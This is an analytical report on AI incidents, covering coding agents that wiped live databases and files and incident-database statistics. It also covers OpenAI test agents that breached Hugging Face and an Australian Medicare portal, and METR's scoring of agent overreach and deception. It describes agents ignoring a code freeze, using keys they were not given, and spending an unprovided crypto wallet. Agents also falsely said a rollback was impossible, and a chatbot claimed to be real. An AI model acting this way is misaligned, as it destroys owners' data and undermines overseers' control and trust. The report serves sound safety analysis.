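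Some users widen an agent's access because the limits get in the way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB after switching on the agent's "Full Access" mode because the restricted mode made it awkward for the agent to create files. According to the post's title, the agent deleted files outside the project folder. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 42% of 207 file incidents and exploits involved harm outside the project.

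### Five cases

The best-known cases differ in how much the agent could access and how much the owner recovered. The evidence for the Claude Code case is one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the post, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarised it.

| Case | What the agent could reach | Time to damage | Recovery | Company's account |
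|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live business database that the test version also used | Unclear | The owner restored the data | Unacceptable; test and live databases now separate |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A live cloud environment, with an engineer's elevated permissions | Unclear | Service returned after about 13 hours, according to press reports | User error, not AI; one service in one region |
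| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and its backups, through a stray access key | About 9 seconds | The hosting company recovered the data about two days later | The key had too much access; the host now delays deletions by 48 hours |
| Claude Code, reported September 2026 | A developer's live project files | 103 seconds for 48,218 files | File history lost, no remote copy | None in SC Media UK's summary |
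| Swedish television season, reported October 2026 | The producer's server, according to a newspaper's sources | Unclear | Raw footage survives, but editors must recut the season | Broadcaster: human error, "not AI", and a failed backup |

In each case, one can ask how large the loss would have been if the AI had made the same mistake with less access, which is a separate question from who was to blame.

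### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit and had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code and, when its database queries came back empty, ran destructive commands on live business data. The app's preview and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin said he had never expected.

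The warnings were instructions to the model, and the database would have accepted the commands regardless. If the test and live databases had been separate, the same commands would have emptied only a test copy. The deletion happened because the model disregarded the freeze, but the loss was so large because the model had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating test and live databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the test database.

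The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that "the rollback did work". This second error was only bad advice, but if Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good. An agent that can act can still cause harm through what it tells people.

### Kiro: "user error" or AI error

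Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in, causing a 13-hour outage. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval Amazon required for such changes. They place the outage in mainland China.

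Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with a person typing commands. It said the event affected only the service customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. It also said no customer had asked about the event. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, and it denied that a second such event had occurred.

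The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since in both the tool had more access than it should have had. Amazon's account explains why the deletion took effect, but not why an agent with a bug to fix would delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but would probably have thought of a smaller repair first. To address the access problem, Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems.

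The outage was long, but it did limited harm because customers could do without the service for a day. The same deletion in a region's main storage service could have stopped thousands of businesses from operating.

### PocketOS: the same deletion through two doors

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It searched for another access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the database and the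 backups that Crane knew about.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contains something close to a controlled comparison. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume at once. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so he could almost certainly have cancelled the deletion if the delay had applied. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes, so the same mistake by the same model would now take a few minutes to undo.

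But the model's mistake contributed more to the harm here than in the Replit case. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules warned against destructive commands. Crane believed that the key could only manage web addresses. He stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules, so buying a better model was not an obvious remedy at the time. The agent enlarged its own access by looking for a key it had not been given, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its mistake from the effect of its access.

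Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab says keys with narrower permissions existed but Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. Either way, a key made for one small job could destroy a company's main database.

When Crane wrote his account, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. That Saturday, customers were arriving at car rental counters that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered all the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Almost no data was permanently lost, but PocketOS and its customers had a weekend of disruption.

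### When the mistake explains more

The developer in the Claude Code case was using the agent to repair software that analysed past prices of stock options. Most of the work went well. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent encountered Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in the current one. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there, at about 470 files a second.

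Here the mistake explains a large part of the loss. The agent had the ordinary access of a program on a developer's own computer, but it misunderstood the links and deleted the project while clearing a test folder. The loss was permanent because the deletion also wrecked the local version history and there was no remote copy. A developer with an up-to-date copy online would have lost perhaps an hour to the same mistake.

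Some cases are almost identical to the example of confused database names in the first section. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The model was newer and more capable than the one at PocketOS, but the outcome was worse for the owner because the backups were poorer.

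It is unclear what part AI played in the Swedish case. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent deleted the finished episodes of the competition show "The Challenge Sverige" after the production company, Mastiff, gave it access to its server. Mia Lindqvist, program director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". She also said that production companies use AI in their work, so AI may still have played some part in the deletion. Neither account describes the agent as a coding agent.

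Whoever or whatever deleted the season, the failed backup would explain the size of the loss. Editors have to recut about a year's work from the raw footage, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November to next year. With a working backup, newspapers might never have reported the deletion.

### Access without a mistake

Even if access explains most of these losses, the model's reliability still matters. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the requirement to approve each command, and whose computers held passwords to the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents deleted tables in those databases. The deletions were correct and nothing was lost, because both were temporary tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild.

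These agents had roughly the same access as the Replit agent and ran the same kind of command. They did no harm because they picked the right tables, but nothing in the setup would have stopped them from deleting the wrong ones. The company did not treat the events as security incidents. A loss occurs only when an agent makes a mistake, and its size depends mostly on the agent's access and the available backups. A company that looks only at its losses would not learn about this sort of risk until an agent had deleted the wrong table.

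In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 65 destructive deletions and found that almost all involved a coding agent that needed no confirmation before running destructive commands. They conclude that requiring approval would prevent most such cases. This is plausible, but their evidence can't establish it, because a deletion that a person refuses never becomes an incident to collect. The collection would look much the same whether approval stopped nine in ten bad deletions or only half. The benefit would also shrink as people tired of approving commands and checked them less carefully. Cyera sells security products, which gives it some reason to recommend controls.

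A delay or a separate test database has an advantage over approval because neither depends on anyone paying attention at the right moment. Railway's 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS even if Crane had approved the deletion himself. The delay would not help against an insecure access check, because that harm begins only when somebody exploits the flaw, possibly months later.

### What one side's account can establish

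Most public information about these cases comes from the people harmed, often within hours. Crane and Lemkin both described their losses before they knew what they could recover, and both got their data back, so a count of permanent losses based on their first posts would be too high by two. The developer in the 48,000-file case deleted the original post, which makes that account hard to check.

Companies also have reasons to shape the story. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that failed, so a misconfigured role is a more comfortable explanation for the company than a bad decision by its agent. The anonymous employees may have known more than Amazon's spokespeople, or they may have known only part of what happened. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without the log of commands and permissions.

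After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism about such details because a chatbot's report about itself can be unreliable. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the command. The record of the request to Railway's servers is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway agree on what the request contained.

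That record can establish which command ran, which key it used, and what it destroyed, but not how often an agent with the same access would repeat the mistake. Someone could estimate that rate by restoring a copy of the PocketOS test environment, breaking the login in the same way, and running the same agent a few hundred times. Two deletions of the volume in 300 runs, for example, would suggest a rate of about 0.7%. The same person could then repeat the test with a newer model or with a key that manages only web addresses.

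## What incident records show for chatbots and agents

The coding losses became known because the people affected wrote about them, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do damage or whether chatbots do less. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, cover far more cases. Both gather press reports of systems that caused harm or controversy, and AIAAIC also covers other kinds of automation. Wang and colleagues copied both on June 17, 2026, when the collections together held 3,754 entries, and looked for failures in the interaction between people and agents.

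### 695 incidents at two levels of autonomy

Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, which makes a comparison possible. They searched by product name, tag and title, found 950 candidates, and checked each against its press coverage. They kept 695 and dropped the other 255 because the case involved no deployed agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure lay elsewhere, such as in a company's handling of data.

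In 453 of the 695 incidents, the user took part in each of the system's contributions, which Wang and colleagues call low autonomy. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Two of the researchers separately classified 139 incidents and almost always agreed on the level of autonomy.

The two autonomy levels don't quite match advisory and autonomous use. Cursor's customer-support bot counts as high autonomy, although it only wrote text. It falsely told customers that a login bug was company policy, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. An Alexa in Portland that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee counts as low autonomy, although it took action. The high level also includes both agents that wait for a person to approve their plan and agents that report only when they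 have finished.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One incident can belong to several, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
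| People could not see what the system was doing | 19 | 19 |
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 |
| The system went beyond what the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| Somebody could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or bring in a person failed | 25 | 17 |
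| People could not undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The system's behavior drifted over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| Permissions given for one purpose carried over to others | 16 | 28 |
| People came to depend on the system | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds of failure occur at both low and high autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy mostly changes the form a failure takes. When a low-autonomy failure was hard to repair, the problem was usually a false statement that kept recurring or that a company would not correct. At high autonomy, it was usually something the agent had already changed. One agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user.

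Wang and colleagues found no kind of failure unique to agents, but they acknowledge that this result depends partly on their method. They built their categories from incidents that mostly involved low autonomy, and a set made up mainly of agents acting alone might have produced different categories.

The clearest contrast in the table is for incidents where a problem was visible but there was no time to stop it. These make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others, as one would expect if removing the person raises the chance that an error takes effect.

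### Why the counts are not rates

Wang and colleagues warn that these numbers don't measure how common each failure is, and they draw no conclusions from the differences in size. The databases lean towards severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing newer systems with older ones.

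The collections are also far from complete. Only 29 of the 950 candidates appeared in both databases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents in the databases alone, about a quarter of the true total.

Even a more complete count of incidents would need to be compared with the total number of errors. The study counted 242 incidents in which systems acted alone and 453 in which a person was involved. If systems acting alone made 5% of all AI errors over the decade, one of their errors was about ten times as likely to end up in the study as an error made with a person involved. If they made half of all errors, it was about half as likely. Nobody knows the actual share.

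The databases also include an event only after it has caused harm or controversy. Errors that someone caught are missing, so the entries cannot show how often errors get through, which is one of the two parts of the consequence per error. The entries offer some evidence about the other part, severity, but they depend on what journalists choose to cover. An agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31 made the news because it was a novelty, while a chatbot's wrong answer usually has to do serious damage to be covered. The average severity of the published cases could therefore make chatbots look worse than they are.

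### Deaths after conversations

Some of the most serious harms in the study came from conversation alone. A 14-year-old boy began using Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities, in April 2023. Over the next ten months he formed a romantic attachment to one of the chatbots and withdrew from his family and friends, though his mother tried to limit his use. He died by suicide in February 2024. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot had been "fueling his obsessive attachment". A Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of talking to Eliza, a companion chatbot made by Chai. The chatbot had reinforced his anxiety about the climate and encouraged self-sacrifice.

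In a third case, a chatbot persona on Meta's platform told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

These accounts come from a lawsuit and press reports. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. But if the accounts are broadly right, chatbots that could not take actions contributed to three deaths, in addition to the two alleged in the medication and overdose lawsuits.

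Advice can do as much harm as action because the person who follows it can do things that nobody can undo. Restricting a chatbot's permissions does not limit the severity of the harm when the user is the one who acts. The remaining protection is the user's judgment, and in these cases that judgment was weak or the conversation had weakened it. A teenager who has spent ten months confiding in a chatbot can hardly judge its advice independently. The man who set out to meet the persona would not have gone if he had known it was not a real person, but the chatbot had told him it was.

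A person was involved at every step here and that did not help, nor would an approval prompt have helped. "One error" is also hard to define in a relationship that lasts for months, because the harm may come from thousands of messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Dividing the harm by the number of flawed messages would give a tiny figure for each and obscure their combined effect.

### Who is harmed, how fast and how many at once

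In the companion-chatbot cases, the harmed person was the user, and the harm built up over weeks or months. Family and friends had time to notice, and the boy's mother did. Agents can cause harm in seconds, as at PocketOS. At a financial services firm, someone sent an agent a request that looked like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The export needed no approval and appeared in the firm's log only after the data had left. The customers had no part in the exchange and no chance to object.

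AI systems that aren't agents can also cause harm quickly and affect many people. Apple's notification software announced that a player had won a darts championship before the final had taken place, and nobody could intervene because the software generated and delivered the text in a single step. NewsBreak, a news app, published an AI-written story about a Christmas Day murder that never happened, and the local police had to deny it. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Many showed real people who had not consented. Users deliberately requested the images, so this was misuse as well as a system failure, but it harmed people who had never used the chatbot.

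A fault in a popular chatbot also reaches all its users at about the same time. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts how OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The post also blames the model for delusions and suicides that happened after the withdrawal, but this is an opinion and would need much better evidence.

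An agent's error can harm the public in fewer steps than a chatbot's. A chatbot's false statement harms the public only if people read it and believe it or pass it on. An agent can harm thousands of strangers with a single data export or flawed access check. Lovable's agent, for example, wrote a flawed access check that exposed 18,697 user records in one app.

### METR's 44 cases

The nonprofit METR keeps a much narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list would not include an agent that confused two database names, because that is an honest mistake.

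METR (2026) scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, such as by breaking out of a closed test environment or acquiring resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each case within its tier.

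Of the 44 cases, 25 involve some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it. The overreach and deception scales don't measure harm, so an agent could score high on both and damage nothing, or score zero on both and accidentally wipe a hospital's records.

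The list also depends heavily on who publishes. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Two more came anonymously from companies, and 24 came from public documents. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company issues with new models, and 13 concern a single model. Anthropic's large share may be due more to its willingness to describe such cases in detail than to how its models behave. The total was still 44 when The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* appeared, which suggests that METR had not yet added the year's best-known breach.

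### What OpenAI published

That breach happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing models internally without the safeguards it uses in public products, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

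OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted without authorisation. The page listed 19 by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and the latest from October 6. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases critical. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name, after the site had refused the request. Another AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. In the other critical case, a model that was looking up public data got into internal systems and changed them. In a third case, which OpenAI discovered about three months later, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it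 and spent money from the wallet to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model raised the question of permission and then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned".

Other activity did even less damage. OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been nearly dormant for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents also read public information on sites run by the SEC and the US Census Bureau, and that OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised the SEC's systems.

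### The Australian Medicare portal

The case with the largest political effect involved an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, wrote a small test file, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

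OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It notified the Australian agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there read the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week later.

The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything, and the deputy prime minister described the information as "not particularly sensitive", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, which researchers relied on, and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and a review, and now plans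 new AI legislation with a dedicated regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The direct harm was small, and most of the burden came from finding out what had happened.

The harm was small mainly because of what the server held. The same steps on a server full of patient files could have exposed millions of people, and nobody would have been watching then either. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing. That change would have prevented the breach even if the model had behaved the same way.

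### What the records leave out

Neither database has a field for how much autonomy the system had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the loss. Wang and colleagues had to work out the autonomy level from news stories.

Incident records also leave out permissions, although these often explain the size of the loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and changed the system until the machine no longer worked. Without knowing about the access, a reader could not tell why a language model's mistake disabled a computer. By contrast, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, an AI-written database entry, does not identify a victim, the agents' permissions or the amount lost. Its summary also combines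 experiments with real attacks, but the entry counts as one incident.

Incident records also leave out near misses, the errors that someone caught in time. Failures inside companies stay hidden unless someone has a reason to publish them. No US law required OpenAI to disclose its cases, according to Fortune (2026), while the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said the field has no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehavior.

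A company's own tally is therefore best treated as a set of leads. Outside researchers made the wiki posts public before OpenAI did. The research group Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to any company. Accounts can conflict even on basic facts. Australia's prime minister gave July 18 as the date of the Medicare breach, a month later than the documents do.

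OpenAI's 19 cases among billions of runs would be a very low rate, but these are only the cases the company found and chose to publish. A developer that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more cases, and might look less safe than one that never searches.

### Do agents do more harm per error?

The records give fair support to one part of the claim, that an error is harder to stop once a system acts without a person. In the overwhelming majority of incidents where people saw a problem but had no time to stop it, the system was in the lead. The errors in the individual cases were hard to stop because the deletion, export or payment was complete before anyone could respond.

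The incident records give much less support to the idea that harm is worse when AI takes action than when it gives advice. People died after conversations with chatbots, while some of the most alarming agent behavior, including the Medicare breach, did little lasting damage. That could change as agents gain access to more valuable systems, but so far severity has depended on what the agent could access or, with a chatbot, on who was using it.

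Errors by agents probably still do more harm on average than errors by chatbots, since most of a chatbot's wrong answers presumably have no consequences, but no incident database can confirm this. Wang and colleagues propose testing the same model on the same task with different permissions and recording what the user could see, stop and undo. In their example, the agent that bought the eggs would only have listed prices if it had been unable to pay.

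## Telling changes in model reliability from changes in use

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Meanwhile, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that new models solved more test tasks and broke fewer rules while doing so. Incidents can rise while models improve because the number of incidents depends on how often models err, how many tasks people give them, and how many of those tasks the models carry out alone.

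### Fewer errors, more harm

Total harm is the sum of the harm in each deployment mode $m$:

$$\text{Total} = \sum_m N_m \times p_m \times (q_m s_m)$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of tasks in that mode, $p_m$ is the error rate, and $q_m s_m$ is the consequence per error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give an AI system 100 million tasks in each of two years. From the first year to the second, a better model cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%, while the share of tasks the system carries out alone rises from 10% to 40%. It only gives advice on the rest. An error costs $1 on average when the system gives advice and $50 when it acts alone.

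| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory tasks | 90 million | 60 million |
| Autonomous tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Harm from advisory use | $3.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Harm from autonomous use | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total harm | $23.6 million | $41.2 million |

The system made half as many errors in the second year, but harm rose by 75% because the average error cost $20.60, up from $5.90. Errors in autonomous use doubled from 400,000 to 800,000, because four times as many tasks ran unattended and the error rate only halved. To keep harm level, the error rate would have had to fall about 3.5-fold, to 1.15%. Better backups could also have kept harm level, with no further change to the model, if they had cut the cost of an autonomous error from $50 to $28.

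### How much each change contributed

How much harm the better model prevents depends on whether the model or the mix of tasks changes first. If the model improves first, harm falls from $23.6 million to $11.8 million, and the new mix then adds $29.4 million. If the mix changes first, harm rises to $82.4 million, and the better model then removes $41.2 million. Harm ends at $41.2 million either way, but the better model prevents more in the second case because the new mix has already made errors more expensive.

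The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way around this in 1955, for comparing rates between populations with different make-ups. Her method values each change at the average of the two years. The average error cost over the two years is $13.25, and the average error rate is 3%, so

$$\text{fewer errors: } 100\text{m} \times (0.02 - 0.04) \times \$13.25 = -\$26.5\text{m},$$

$$\text{changed mix: } 100\text{m} \times 0.03 \times (\$20.60 - \$5.90) = +\$44.1\text{m}.$$

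Together they give the actual rise of $17.6 million. Each figure is the average of the two routes. Averaging is a convention, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the changed mix has a larger effect than the better model on either route.

### When the average misleads

Harm per task halved in both modes, from 4 cents to 2 cents for advice and from $2 to $1 for autonomous work, but the average across all tasks rose from 23.6 cents to 41.2 cents. A manager who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that the new model was worse. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group can reverse in the combined figures when the relative sizes of the groups change.

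The paradox can also hide a model that is getting worse. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3% while users cut autonomous work from 40% of tasks to 10%, total harm would fall from $41.2 million to $17.7 million.

A shift toward harder tasks can distort the error rate in the same way. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on easy tasks from 1% to 0.5% and on hard tasks from 20% to 10%. If hard tasks grow from a tenth of the work to half of it, the overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 5.25%.

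People seem to be handing over harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That doesn't show that long tasks became typical, but it does suggest that errors per request are a poor guide to whether the model improved.

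An insurer that has to pay for the harm still needs the overall average, but a company deciding whether to replace its old model needs the figures for each mode and difficulty.

### More use and more reporting

Incident databases count reported events, not dollars, so their totals follow a slightly different formula:

$$\text{Reported incidents} = \sum_m N_m \times p_m \times q_m \times \rho_m,$$

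where $\rho_m$ is the chance that somebody reports a harmful event. Severity matters only indirectly, because people are more likely to report serious harm.

Changes in these factors multiply. If use doubled, the error rate halved, and reporting became 50% more likely, reported incidents would rise by 50% while the number of harmful events stayed the same. The AI Incident Database recorded a similar rise of 55% in 2025, but nobody knows how much each factor actually changed.

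The example with 100 million tasks held use constant, which is unrealistic. If the number of tasks had also grown fivefold, harm would have risen almost ninefold, and the error rate would have had to fall 17-fold to keep harm level.

### What the incident databases count

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The database also covers much more than model errors. Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. A convincing deepfake usually comes from a model that did what its user asked, so more capable models can increase the number of malicious incidents.

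The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July (Atherton's August roundup). Of the 148, 76 fall into groups for scams, political influence, synthetic sexual images and other misuse of synthetic media, though a few of these are model errors. Only 11 are in the group for agents and cybersecurity, which also includes cases of criminals using AI as a tool. If that group had doubled, the total would have risen by 7%, so the yearly count is very weak evidence about agents.

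The count also depends on what the editors choose to research. Atherton warns that clusters of entries don't measure how often harm occurs. Some of the newly added events are years old, including one from 2020. About 15 of the 148 concern politics in Kosovo, because Atherton went back through local news coverage there. Without them, the rise from 108 would be 23% instead of 37%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database also keeps updating its totals for past years.

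The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger automated count of news stories. Help Net Security puts it at 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September and about 18,935 by November 10, an increase of roughly 700 a month. The two monthly figures may not be comparable because the second includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but haven't. Recent hazards include a forecast of job losses in Germany and Norway's limits on new data centres.

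The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful correction for media attention, but it doesn't correct for use, because news coverage of AI can grow without people giving it more tasks.

Incident counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. The same monitor recorded a study of nearly 700 separate cases as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

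### The fivefold rise in agent misbehaviour

That study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), covers five months, though some news reports in March 2026 described a fivefold rise in six months. The researchers looked for AI systems that had acted against their users' wishes or hidden what they were doing. They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misconduct or shock, and included an image or a shared conversation. A language model discarded all but 183,420 of these, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. These rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the month from October 12, 2025, to 319 in the month to March 12, 2026.

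More complaining does not fully explain the rise. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and the number of negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, but these counts measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many interactions took place. They say the rise could come from more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting, or a greater tendency of models to misbehave.

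Some usage figures cover roughly the same months. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 15% to 19% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) put the share at 22% to 29% by February 21, 2026. Anthropic said in a February funding announcement that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since January 1. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since early February and that the amount of text it processed had grown fivefold.

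The table shows what would follow if all use of agents had grown at each of these rates.

| Measure of use | Growth in use | Implied change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects with traces of agents | About 1.5-fold | 3.3 times as many |
| Claude Code weekly users | 2-fold | 2.5 times as many |
| Codex weekly users | More than 3-fold | At most 1.6 times as many |
| Text processed by Codex | 5-fold | About the same |

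Agents may therefore have misbehaved three times as often per unit of use, or no more often than before. The Claude Code and Codex figures cover only a few weeks each, so use probably grew more over the full five months, but one fast-growing product doesn't represent all agents. The GitHub figure counts each project once, however much its developers use an agent, so it probably understates the growth in actions.

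The scoring also leaves room for doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If users began to post clearer screenshots, many posts could have moved from 4 to 5 without any change in how agents behaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that, on 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with two human reviewers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other. This agreement makes the scores credible, but it can't correct for a change in what people post.

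The mix of products also changed during the study. OpenClaw, which people often connect to their own email and files, came out in November 2025, and several of the incidents involve it. An old model running in OpenClaw could do things it could not have done in a chat window a month earlier.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

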